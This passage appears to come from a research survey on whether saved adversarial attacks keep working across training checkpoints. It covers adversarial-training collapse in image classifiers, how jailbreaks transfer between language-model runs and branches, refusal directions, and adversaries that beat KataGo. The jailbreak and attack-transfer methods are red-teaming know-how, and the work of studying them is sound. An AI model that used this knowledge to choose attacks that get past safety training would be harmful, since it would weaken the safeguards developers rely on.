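| Error under PGD | 59.9% | 100.0% |
| Gradient alignment (defined below) | 0.95 | 0.05 |

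Both attacks ran afresh against the current weights, so both count as re-optimized. R, when computed from FGSM, falls by 43 points. But the worst-case vulnerability V reaches 100%, because PGD finds a successful attack on every image.

Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the average loss under FGSM. A developer who compared the two attacks early in training would have had good reason to drop PGD to save time, but would then have missed the collapse.

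### How the loss stops being linear

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured linearity by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point η away, still inside the permitted region. Gradient alignment is the average, over images and random points, of

cos(∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y))

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, an image with two pixels might have a gradient of (3, 4). If the gradient nearby is (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, and FGSM would brighten both pixels at either point. If the gradient nearby is (−4, 3), the cosine is 0, and FGSM at the original image still brightens the first pixel even though darkening it would raise the loss at the nearby point.

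Alignment was already 0.85 in the untrained network, which helps explain why FGSM training works at first. It then fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. To see what had changed inside a model, Andriushchenko and Flammarion repeated the experiment on a tiny network with one layer of four filters. After the collapse, one filter had become an edge detector that amplified pixel-level noise. When they set that filter to zero, alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find responsible filters in deep networks, where alignment and collapse are strongly correlated but the internal cause is unknown.

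Wong and colleagues found that starting FGSM at a random point usually prevented the collapse. With a slightly larger step, the trained model reached 46.06% accuracy under PGD. They suggested that the random start helps by showing the model more varied perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by restricting PGD training to perturbations that change every pixel by exactly ε. Accuracy under attack was 50.64% with the restriction and 50.48% without it, so the added variety was evidently unnecessary.

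Their explanation is that a random start shortens the average perturbation, and a linear approximation is more accurate over short distances. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 did almost as well as the version with a random start (45.35% versus 45.60%). Even with a random start, training still collapsed at ε = 10/255.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss: a constant times one minus the gradient alignment. The attack is still a single step, but the penalty keeps the loss linear enough for that step to work. FGSM training with GradAlign did not collapse even at ε = 32/255. It took about three times as long as plain FGSM training because the penalty requires differentiating a gradient.

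Faster methods have since roughly matched or exceeded GradAlign's robustness. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty training methods with the same architecture and settings. On CIFAR-10, GradAlign reached 47.99% accuracy under AutoAttack. N-FGSM, which uses larger random noise, reached 47.77% in about a third of the time, and LIET reached 49.99% in less than half the time. Gradient alignment seems to have remained more useful as a diagnostic than GradAlign has as a training method.

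### When an attack from another model works better

Tramèr and colleagues had already found a way to expose this kind of masking without a multi-step attack. They tested an Inception v3 classifier that Kurakin and others had earlier trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, against a single-step attack. The attack was a variant of FGSM that moves the image towards the label the model considers least likely. With ε = 16/256, the classifier's error rates were:

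| Attack | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 22.0% |
| Single step, computed on the classifier itself | 26.6% |
| Same single step, computed on Inception v4 | 36.3% |
| Two steps, computed on the classifier itself | 58.3% |
| Small random step, then a single step, computed on the classifier itself | 64.8% |

The single-step attack worked better against the adversarially trained classifier when Tramèr and colleagues computed it on a different model. Against an Inception v3 without adversarial training, the direct attack did better, as is usual, with 69.6% compared to at most 43.8% for transferred attacks. The adversarially trained classifier's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary classifier's (0.17 against 0.10), so a check for zero gradients would not have revealed the problem.

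A fixed attack can therefore expose a failure that a re-optimized attack misses. A re-optimized attack uses the target's current weights to search for perturbations, and training can change those weights so that the search no longer finds effective ones. Training the target doesn't change the perturbations in an attack that was computed on another model and saved.

The transferred attack still understated the classifier's vulnerability. It raised the error by about 10 points over the direct single step, whereas adding a random first step raised it by 38. It also came from a separately trained model, not an earlier checkpoint of the same run. Attacks saved before a catastrophic collapse might reveal the collapse in the same way, but one cannot tell from these figures how many would still work.

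The usefulness of a saved attack suite also depends on which attacks it contains. Tramèr and colleagues found that multi-step attacks were stronger than single-step ones against the model they were computed on, but transferred less reliably to other models. Attacks computed on a model with masked gradients were weak against other models as well as against that model. Those from the adversarially trained Inception v3 fooled the ordinary Inception v3 on 36.4% of images, compared with 43.8% for those from Inception v4. A suite computed after masking sets in would therefore be a poor test of robustness.

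The proposed defence, ensemble adversarial training, applies the same idea to training. The attacked images in each batch come either from the current model or from one of several fixed models. The current model cannot weaken attacks computed on the fixed models, so it has to learn to resist them. For Inception v3 trained with three fixed models, the highest error under any transferred attack fell from 40.8% to 33.4%, while the error under the direct single-step attack rose from 26.6% to 43.3%.

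The new classifier would thus have looked much less robust than the old one under a rerun of the training attack, but more robust under transferred attacks. Direct attacks with several steps or a random start succeeded about as often on both. Ensemble training had improved robustness to an attacker without access to the weights, but had done little against one with full access.

### Following a collapse between epochs

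Checkpoints saved once per epoch show the collapse as a sudden jump. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved checkpoints as often as every 25 batches while repeating FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Most of the fall in robust accuracy took 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%.

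Three-step PGD failed as a check in these runs, because accuracy under it rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was breaking the model. A five-step check had worked for Wong and colleagues, so the number of steps needed may depend on the run. An evaluator has little reason to trust a short attack merely because it has more than one step.

Over the 200 to 300 batches before the fall, the cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack dropped from 0.79 to 0.32. An evaluator would have to compute the cosine several times per epoch to notice this warning.

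Pan also examined why training does not correct the problem. Many training programs keep a running average of recent weights alongside the current ones, and the model with averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robustness. Minimizing the loss therefore did almost nothing to push the collapsed weights back toward the robust ones.

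Pan's remedy resets the weights to their average when PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best. Pan applied it to a newer training method that had collapsed in half of its runs, and none of the four runs with the reset collapsed. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are still compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

Other papers look for the cause in what the model learns. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* reports that a collapsed model has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a model learns to respond to a hidden trigger pattern. Tramèr and colleagues found that attacks computed on collapsed models are also weak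 against other models, which recognizing a trigger would not by itself explain.

### Robust overfitting and the choice of checkpoint

Robustness can also decline in a way that rerunning the training attack does reveal. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained models against PGD and tested them with PGD. On CIFAR-10, error on attacked test images reached its minimum shortly after epoch 100, when the schedule first reduced the learning rate (the size of each weight update). It then rose for most of the remaining 100 epochs, although error on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on four datasets:

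| Dataset | ε | Lowest error under PGD | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The figures for the best checkpoints are lower bounds on vulnerability, so a stronger attack could shrink the decline, but it probably would not remove it. On smaller CIFAR-10 networks trained against PGD, Pan and Yao found that accuracy was 4 to 5 points lower under AutoAttack than under ten-step PGD. Even if a drop of that size applied only to the best checkpoint, it would be smaller than the 8-point decline.

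Robust overfitting and catastrophic overfitting require different checks. A stronger attack exposes catastrophic overfitting even on the training images. Robust overfitting appears under the training attack, but only on images the model has not trained on. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal either problem. In the CIFAR-10 run of Rice and colleagues, error on clean images fell from 13.9% to 13.4% as robustness declined. A suite containing only the attacks that worked on the best checkpoint would also miss the decline.

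The last checkpoint is therefore often the wrong one to keep, and comparing one method's best checkpoint with another's last can be misleading. The TRADES method had a reported error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which researchers took for a substantial advance over PGD training. Rice and colleagues found that this result depended on stopping early, and that ordinary PGD training reached 42.3% under the same attack when they also picked its best checkpoint.

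Choosing the checkpoint that does best on the test images inflates its score, because the choice exploits chance variation in those images. Rice and colleagues instead set aside 1,000 training images and chose the checkpoint with the lowest error under PGD on them. Its test error was 46.9%, only 0.2 percentage points higher than that of the checkpoint that did best on the test set (46.7%).

Recent work adds detail to these findings without contradicting them. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examines test images that the best checkpoint classifies correctly under attack but the last checkpoint does not. The last checkpoint still classifies these images correctly without an attack, but its accuracy on them falls steeply as ε grows. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a form of adversarial training in which the attacker and the model optimize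 different objectives, and reports that the method's best and last checkpoints perform similarly.

In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), the recent optimizer Muon made much faster early progress than two standard ones, but several runs still overfitted late in training. For models meant to resist several kinds of perturbation, the paper recommends choosing the checkpoint by its accuracy on held-out images against all of them together.

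Choosing the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under attack can select a model that isn't robust if the attack fails at some checkpoints. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, selecting by FGSM accuracy would have favored the collapsed model (86.7%) over the robust one (43.5%). Selecting by PGD is much safer, but Pan reports a run in which accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed high on the held-out images even though the model's robustness on the test set had collapsed.

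Pan and Yao's results for a method called ELLE suggest a similar case. They chose each checkpoint by its accuracy under ten-step PGD. Over three runs on CIFAR-10, the chosen models averaged 47.19% accuracy under 50-step PGD but only 32.46% under AutoAttack, where the standard deviation was 25 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce those AutoAttack figures. The PGD figures would likewise fit two runs near 52% and one near 37%, so a collapsed model may have looked moderately robust even under 50-step PGD.

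## How well an attack carries over between epochs and training runs

Attacks saved before a catastrophic collapse can expose it only if enough of them still work afterwards. Several groups have measured how long attacks last, and their results differ widely. Attacks kept more than 90% of their strength over three epochs in one training run, while an attack in another run lost more than 80% of its effect over two epochs.

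### Ratios for measuring transfer

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, used two measures of how well attacks made on a source model work on a target model. Error-rate transferability compares how many of the attacked images each model misclassifies. Loss transferability compares the loss that those images cause on each model. Zheng and colleagues defined both as source divided by target but treated higher values as better transfer, so they presumably meant the inverse. If F₀ is the attack's success rate on the source and Fₜ its success rate on the target, the first measure is

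error-rate transferability = Fₜ / F₀

The loss can give earlier warning, because an attack may weaken for some time before the target starts to classify the image correctly.

The ratio Fₜ / F₀ also falls when the target is harder to attack by any method. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, therefore divide by the success rate of fresh attacks on the target, Rₜ, and call the result normalized transfer. Since the attacks were fresh on the source, F₀ equals R₀, and the two measures are related by

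Fₜ / F₀ = (Fₜ / Rₜ) × (Rₜ / R₀)

In the invented example from the first section, the success rate of frozen attacks fell from 90% to 20%, while that of re-optimized attacks fell from 90% to 70%. The frozen rate therefore fell to 0.22 of its original value, which is the product of 0.29 (20/70) and 0.78 (70/90). Only the 0.29 measures transfer decay, because it compares frozen attacks with re-optimized ones on the same later checkpoint. The 0.78 compares re-optimized attacks on the later checkpoint with those on the earlier one.

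Normalized transfer is reliable only when the fresh attack is strong. If gradient masking weakens the search for a fresh attack, Rₜ falls and the old attacks seem to have carried over better than they did. A normalized transfer above 1 shows that the fresh attack was too weak, as with the single-step attacks on the adversarially trained Inception v3 in the previous section, where it was 1.36.

### Neighbouring epochs of adversarial training

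Zheng and colleagues trained a classifier against PGD and saved copies from the three epochs just before the target checkpoint. They attacked each copy and tested the target on the resulting images. For comparison, they did the same with three models trained the same way from different random seeds. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, attacks made on the earlier epochs scored above 0.93 on both measures, higher than attacks made on the models from other seeds.

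The error-rate measure slightly overstates how well an attack carries over, because it also counts images that the target would misclassify without an attack. A CIFAR-10 model that Zheng and colleagues trained in this way made errors on 12.5% of clean images and 52.9% of attacked ones. At those rates, an attack that did nothing would still score 0.24, and a score of 0.93 means about 91% of the errors caused by the attack remain.

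They then used this persistence to save computation by starting PGD at each epoch from the perturbation saved at the previous one. On CIFAR-10, one step per epoch over ten epochs produced the same loss as a 12-step attack on the last checkpoint alone. On MNIST, one step per epoch over 40 epochs matched a 35-step attack. Steps taken against slightly older weights therefore raised the loss about as much, on average, as steps against the current ones.

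Training on these accumulated perturbations also improved robustness. With one attack step per epoch, the CIFAR-10 model had 50.96% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 22.3% for single-step training that started each attack from scratch.

Zheng and colleagues noted that weights tend to change drastically early in training, so perturbations from that period are of little use later. On CIFAR-10 they discarded the accumulated perturbations every ten epochs and started again from small random ones, which they did not need to do on MNIST.

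Saved attacks can also become less effective when the weights have hardly changed. Training programs usually crop and flip images at random, so a perturbation saved in one epoch may not line up with the same image in the next. Accuracy under PGD fell from 50.96% to 42.55% without a step to realign the perturbations. For language models, a new system prompt or chat format could presumably have a similar effect on saved attacks.

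How well an attack carries over also depends on the epoch at which the evaluator builds it. *Going Further* (2023) reports a 150-epoch run on CIFAR-10 in which the learning rate dropped at epochs 50 and 100. Attacks made between epochs 51 and 55 transferred best to each of ten other models. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) likewise found that attacks from partly trained models transferred better than those from the finished one. Both papers' results concern transfer to other models, so they don't show which epoch's attacks carry over best to later checkpoints in the same run.

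### An image jailbreak that fades within one run

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, measured an attack's decay over a longer stretch of training. They trained a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, for one epoch and optimized an image that made it comply with many different harmful requests. They then continued training on the same data and tried the image again after 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3 epochs.

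A language model judged how harmful and helpful the answers were. The score was about 87.5% at epoch 1 and about 40% at epoch 3, compared with about 30% without an attack. Measured from that baseline, the image kept roughly a sixth of its effect:

(40 − 30) / (87.5 − 30) ≈ 0.17

The extra training had probably not made the model any safer, because images optimized on one or more models jailbroke all of those models. A developer who tested the later checkpoints only with the saved image would have recorded a large false gain in robustness.

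Two more epochs of training weakened the attack far more here than three had in the classifier. One possible reason is that the model changed more. Going from one epoch to three triples the amount of training, whereas three more epochs at the end of a long run add little, often at a low learning rate. Another is that the jailbreak image had a harder task. It had to steer whole answers to many requests, while Zheng and colleagues needed only a wrong label for each image. These experiments cannot separate the two explanations.

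Schaeffer and colleagues also compared models that started from identical weights but trained differently. When the target had seen additional training data, the image scored 40% to 60%, against a baseline of about 15%. When the target was trained in two stages instead of one, the image did not transfer at all, despite the identical starting weights. In two-stage training, developers first train only the connector between the vision and language components, then train the connector and the language model together.

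An image optimized against eight closely related models at once achieved near-maximal scores on a held-out ninth, except when the ninth was the two-stage model. An evaluator who wants a suite of attacks that keeps working on later checkpoints might therefore optimize each attack on several checkpoints together, but would still need new attacks whenever a new training stage begins.

### Repeating a pretraining run

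A developer may also restart training from scratch. Chang and colleagues tested whether a second pretraining run on the same data produces a model with the same weaknesses. They used one-billion-parameter language models from DataDecide, a public collection, covering 25 data recipes with three pretraining seeds each. A recipe is a particular choice of sources, filtering and mixing, and a seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. They gave each of the 75 base models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which made 150 models.

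For each model and jailbreak prompt, they recorded the share of 20 responses that did not refuse. They then correlated these rates across prompts for every pair of models. Because sampling noise would keep even two identical models from correlating perfectly, they corrected each correlation r for the reliability ρ of the two sets of measurements:

corrected r = r / √(ρₐρᵦ)

If two models correlate at 0.76 and each has a reliability of 0.95, for instance, the corrected correlation is 0.80. The table gives the corrected correlations and three tests of whether findings on one model hold for the other:

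| What the two models share | Correlation | Best attack template stays best | Reliable prompt stays reliable | Lead of 10–20 points reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 67% | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 27% | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | | 58.7% | 26.6% |

The comparison covered 91 attack templates, which are wrappers into which an attacker can insert different harmful requests. A prompt is reliable if the model fails to refuse it at least nine times in ten. The last column covers pairs of templates whose success rates on the first model differed by 10 to 20 percentage points.

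Most of the change in which prompts work comes with a new pretraining run, and new data adds little. Still, a model's most effective prompts worked almost as often on another run of the same data (see the first section). The strongest jailbreaks tend to work on all these models, which keeps the average success rate high even though many other prompts work on one model and fail on another. A developer would therefore see little decay in the overall rate but much more in the set of known attacks that still work.

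The 75.0% figure for models from the same pretraining run makes them look more different than they are, because some prompts lose their reliable status by chance. A prompt with a true success rate of 90% has only about a 68% chance of succeeding in at least 18 of 20 new samples. The drop from 75.0% to 60.9% is a better measure of the effect of a new pretraining run.

Reusing the seed made models only slightly more alike. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with the same seed, but on different hardware and software from the original. Models from these runs correlated at 0.844 on average, much closer to the 0.81 for models from separate seeds than to the 0.98 for models from the same run. Even the two repeats, which used the same hardware as each other, correlated at only 0.851. Tiny differences in graphics processors' arithmetic seem to be enough to make runs diverge. Models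 that shared only the initial weights, or only the data order, were no more alike than models that shared neither.

How often a model breaks and which prompts break it follow different patterns. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variation in average vulnerability, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the safety training for 19%, although the margins of error were wide. A comparison of two recipes using one model of each would disagree with the six-model averages 23.4% of the time.

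The automatic judge is a weak point because it misses refusals. It put average vulnerability at 52.8%, but an audit lowered the figure to 27.8%. Chang and colleagues checked the main result by labelling 1,200 responses by hand. With these labels, models from the same pretraining run were still more alike than models from different runs, with an uncorrected correlation 0.156 higher. The difference was 0.203 with the judge's labels on the same responses.

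These results are limited evidence about checkpoints. The models are small, the prompts are fixed, and all the comparisons are between finished models rather than steps along one run. The pairs with a shared pretraining run come closest to a developer's situation, because both models continue from the same base model. But they differ only in the order of their later training, while a real update usually changes the content of that training.

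### Branches that differ in the last one per cent

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, studied models that are closer to neighbouring checkpoints. They split the training run of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model into six branches after 49 billion tokens, or word fragments. Each branch trained on another 500 million tokens, about 1% of the training so far, from a different source. All six then went through the same supervised fine-tuning (learning from example answers) and the same preference optimization (learning from pairs of better and worse answers).

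After supervised fine-tuning, the branches behaved almost identically, with refusal and capability scores within about a point of each other. Preference optimization then reduced refusal of harmful requests by 32.2 points in the branch last trained on web text, but by 24.0 points in the branch last trained on safety text. Further training with reinforcement learning on arithmetic produced a similar split, with drops of 16.9 and 6.1 points, respectively.

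When Lu and colleagues gave two branches the same safety text and web text in opposite orders, the branch that ended on safety text lost less refusal on all three test sets. The effect shrank as the final portion became a smaller share of training, from 9.1 points at about 1% to 0.5 points at about 0.01%. The evidence at 0.1% was mixed.

Lu and colleagues measured refusals of harmful requests and did not test whether optimized attacks transfer. Still, their results are evidence against judging the distance between checkpoints by test scores alone. An attack suite that works equally well on two checkpoints with the same scores could have quite different success rates on them after both receive the same update. Neither update in the study was meant to change safety, but both made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests, so success rates on fixed inputs need not fall during training.

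### Attack strength and similar representations

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for ways to predict transfer. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models and sampled ten responses to each. A prompt's strength on the source model is the average score a judge gives its ten responses. The prompt succeeds on the target model if at least one of its ten responses there scores 0.5 or higher.

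The similarity measure compares the internal activations that two models produce at the end of each of 10,000 harmless prompts. In each model, every prompt is linked to its 100 nearest neighbours, the other prompts with the closest activations. Similarity is the number of links found in both models divided by the number found in either. For example, with two neighbours instead of 100, if a prompt's neighbours were B and C in one model and C and D in the other, the models would share one link out of three.

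An attack's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target model better when the two models were more similar. Attacks never transferred weakly between very similar models, but they also transferred well between some dissimilar ones. High similarity is therefore a good reason to expect old attacks to keep working, but low similarity is weaker evidence that they will fail.

Angell and colleagues then tried to improve transfer by training source models to imitate a target's answers to harmless requests while keeping their own refusals of harmful ones. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks from the trained source transferred better in all three pairs tested, for both the fixed prompts and newly optimized suffixes (strings added to the end of a request). This is evidence that similarity helps cause transfer, although the training also changed other things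 about the source, including which jailbreaks counted as strong on it.

The similarity measure needs no attacks, so a developer could compute it between every pair of checkpoints. Average strength is useful for building a suite, because an attack that works in nine responses out of ten has more room to weaken than one that worked once, and is less likely to have been included by luck.

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) examines a direction in an OLMo model's activations that controls whether the model refuses. The base model barely refuses, but the direction is present after supervised fine-tuning and stays closely aligned through the later training stages. An attack that works by suppressing this direction would probably keep working across those stages. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that requests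 whose activations align less with the refusal direction are easier to jailbreak, and that attacks on them transfer more.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) finds that post-training largely builds the refusal mechanism, and that its precursor in late pretraining points in a very different direction. Safety training may build refusal from the representations each pretraining run produces, so that the gaps in refusal differ between runs. That would reconcile this result with the finding that which jailbreaks work depends on the pretraining run.

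### Attacks carried into and between robust models

Adversarial training can make old attacks useless even when the architecture stays the same. Wang and colleagues attacked two versions of an image classifier called ResNet-50, one ordinary and one adversarially trained, with ten-step PGD at ε = 4/255. Their results amount to a small cross-checkpoint table:

| Attack made on | Success on the ordinary version | Success on the robust version |
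|---|---|---|
| Ordinary version | 100.0% | 0.4% |
| Robust version | 5.6% | 32.2% |

If these were successive checkpoints, the success rate of a suite frozen at the first would fall by 99.6 points. With fresh attacks it would fall by 67.8 points, so the other 31.8 are transfer decay. The robust version is much harder to attack, but the frozen suite makes it look almost invulnerable. A suite built on the robust version would have the opposite bias, with success rising from 5.6% on the first checkpoint to 32.2% on the robust one.

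Wang and colleagues mainly argue that robust models share weaknesses. Among four adversarially trained classifiers with different architectures, attacks made on one succeeded on another 1.4% to 13.6% of the time. Dividing by the success rate of direct attacks gives a normalized transfer of 10% to 32%. That is more than the 1% transfer from the ordinary ResNet-50 to its robust counterpart, but most attacks that succeeded on one classifier still failed on another.

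The evidence that attacks carry over is much stronger for purifiers, components that try to remove a perturbation before the classifier sees the image. Attacks made on one purifier succeeded 80.4% of the time on average across eight others and an undefended classifier. All these systems used the same classifier, which probably helped, but that can't be the whole explanation because success also depended heavily on which purifier the attack was made on. Against the purifier DiffPure, the main attack succeeded 63.6% of the time, while one made on a simple averaging filter succeeded only 7.4% of the time.

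Large perturbations can make transfer look better than it is. At ε = 16/255, PGD attacks generated on one robust classifier fooled four ordinary ones 68% to 96% of the time. Wang and colleagues warn that a perturbation this large may damage the image enough to confuse any model. They therefore prefer a smaller limit and test only on images that every model in the comparison classifies correctly without an attack.

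### When to expect fast or slow decay

A frozen attack should lose effectiveness slowly between checkpoints late in a run, when the learning rate is low and the training objective stays the same. It should lose effectiveness faster early in training, after a new training stage, or after a fresh pretraining run. Knowing what changed between two models is therefore more useful for predicting this loss than counting the epochs or release numbers between them.

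Training aimed at an attack can make it quickly lose effectiveness, even when the weights change very little. *Snare* (2026) describes a defence that adds a small trained adapter to a language model, after which suffixes optimized on the original model no longer work. That adapter was designed to mislead the search for such suffixes, but ordinary safety training on recent successful jailbreaks could unintentionally have a similar effect.

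Transfer probably also depends on how closely an attack fits the model it was developed on. The image jailbreak lost most of its effect within one run, while public jailbreak prompts worked nearly as well on a separately pretrained model. The comparison is loose because the models and attacks differ in many ways, but it is consistent with the idea that gradient searches exploit details of one set of weights, while people write prompts that exploit behaviors common to many models. *REPRO* (2026) reports that attacks found on Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with minimal adaptation. This is an informal observation, and attacks that have been adapted, even minimally, are no longer a frozen suite.

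The apparent rate of decay also depends on how success is defined. *APort Vault* (2026) replayed 2,809 attacks on 14 models acting as payment agents, and counted an attack as successful if it led to a money transfer that the rules did not permit. Only 83 attacks succeeded against any model, and 43 of those succeeded against exactly one. Attacks carried over far more readily when success meant only that the model requested a forbidden payment. An evaluator who counts only completed harm may therefore see old attacks fail on a new checkpoint, even though the checkpoint still takes the first steps towards that harm.

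*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) replays attacks from each of four generations of Google's Gemma models on the other three. It treats high success of old attacks on newer models as a sign that safety improvements were superficial. This inference is reasonable, but low success would not show that the improvements were deep, because fresh attacks can still work when old ones fail. In the ResNet-50 example, old attacks succeeded on 0.4% of images and fresh ones on 32.2%.

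## KataGo under fixed and retrained adversaries

The attacks described so far were images or text. In a game, an attack can also be a program that has learned to beat the model. Researchers have trained such programs, called adversaries, against KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go. KataGo's developers publish checkpoints from throughout its training, so anyone can test one adversary on many checkpoints and retrain it when it stops winning.

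### How an adversary learns to beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each can capture the other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo uses a neural network to rate each possible move and estimate who will win, and it trains by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches ahead, using the network to evaluate positions that might follow. The number of visits measures how much it searches. With one visit, KataGo plays directly from the network's move ratings.

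Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo's strongest network of mid-2022 played at the level of a weak professional when limited to one visit per move, and better than any human with more than 128. The threat model should specify the number of visits, because the same weights are harder to beat when KataGo searches more.

Wang and colleagues trained each adversary in games against a frozen copy of KataGo, called the victim. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit the victim and not imitate it. To plan ahead, it queried the victim's network for likely replies, but it had no access to the weights or gradients. An untrained adversary loses almost every game against a strong victim, so they started with an early KataGo checkpoint. As the adversary's win rate rose, they switched to later checkpoints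 and then gave the victim more search visits.

A frozen adversary has fixed weights, but its moves still depend on what its opponent does, and it can query the network it is currently playing. It should therefore carry over to new checkpoints better than a saved image or prompt, which cannot respond to the target.

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against the 2022 network at one visit. It got KataGo to pass, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that forbids KataGo from passing while a move could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the protected version. When they repeated the training against that version, the new adversary won all 1,048 games at one visit.

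The rule also introduced a weakness, because in some positions every move except a pass loses stones. Another adversary learned to create these positions. It beat the protected network but lost to the unprotected one, much like the attacks behind the robustness negative flips in the first section.

The adversary that won all 1,048 games exploits what Wang and colleagues call the cyclic weakness. It lets KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones with a closed ring, then surrounds that ring from outside. KataGo typically predicts an almost certain win until shortly before it loses the ring and the game, although a person who had played for a few months might have seen how to save the ring.

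With 4,096 visits, KataGo's 2022 network without the passing rule lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the cyclic adversary. With ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, it still lost 72% of 50 games. The adversary loses to amateurs, so it can only beat KataGo by exploiting a specific flaw, not by playing better Go overall.

Wang and colleagues measured training compute in V100 GPU-days, each equal to one Nvidia V100 processor running for a day. Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of their estimate for KataGo's own training. The share is 10% under a later estimate of KataGo's training compute.

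### Attacks on early and late checkpoints

Wang and colleagues tracked the cyclic adversary's win rate against three KataGo checkpoints as the adversary trained. Checkpoint 39 was a small network with 6 blocks of layers, checkpoint 127 had 20 blocks, and checkpoint 505, the 2022 network, had 40. Early in training, the adversary learned to beat checkpoint 39, but that attack transferred poorly to the two later checkpoints. The finished adversary beat checkpoints 127 and 505 but did badly against checkpoint 39. Wang and colleagues concluded that different checkpoints have unique vulnerabilities, although some of the difference may be due to the network's growth.

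The early checkpoint apparently resisted the later attack without detecting it. A Go expert on the team studied sampled games and suggested that checkpoint 39 played many defensive moves whether or not they were needed, as human beginners do. Some of those moves happened to save the threatened stones.

Further training against one checkpoint can also make an attack less general. The adversary that exploited passing beat both checkpoint 127 and checkpoint 505 more than 90% of the time for much of its training. As it continued to train against checkpoint 505, its win rate against checkpoint 127 fell to about 22%. An evaluator who plans to use a frozen adversary on other checkpoints might therefore do better with an earlier version than with the one that scores highest against the checkpoint it was trained on.

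### The defence of December 2022

From December 2022, KataGo's main developer, David Wu, started about 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. The fixed adversary's win rate then fell steadily. Against a network from May 2023, the adversary won 0 of 50 games at 32 visits and 0 of 400 at 1,600 visits. Even at one visit, it won only 118 of 2,000.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the adversary against the newer networks, which took another 1,155 GPU-days. The fine-tuned adversary won 188 of 400 games (47%) against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 (17.5%) at 100,000 visits. It still used a ring, but at the side of the board instead of in a corner.

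Together with results on the old network, these figures make a small cross-checkpoint table:

| Adversary | Wins against the 2022 network | Wins against the May 2023 network |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.3% (4,096 visits) | 0% (1,600 visits) |
| Fine-tuned | 55.8% | 47.0% (4,096 visits) |

The two adversaries faced victims with different visit counts, but this makes the contrast more convincing. The original adversary lost every game, while the fine-tuned adversary won almost half of its games against a victim that searched more.

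The result of a frozen test depends heavily on which adversary it uses. Between the two networks, the original adversary's win rate falls by 97.3 points, while the fine-tuned adversary's falls by only 8.8. When each network faces the adversary trained against it, the win rate falls by 50.3 points, about half the decline measured with the original adversary.

Even that may overstate the defence's strength, because Wang and colleagues stopped fine-tuning at a conference deadline while the win rate was still rising. They roughly extrapolated that the adversary might pass 90% after about 10,000 GPU-days. The original adversary, trained from a random start, had reached 94% against the 2022 network with the passing rule after 1,206 GPU-days. If the extrapolation is right, the defence increased the compute needed for a win rate above 90% about eightfold.

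### Old and new adversaries at equal search

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024. They trained a new adversary for 1,098 GPU-days, starting from the fine-tuned one. It won 65% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the new adversary's games to KataGo's training, and the same adversary won only 3% of games against the May network at the same number of visits.

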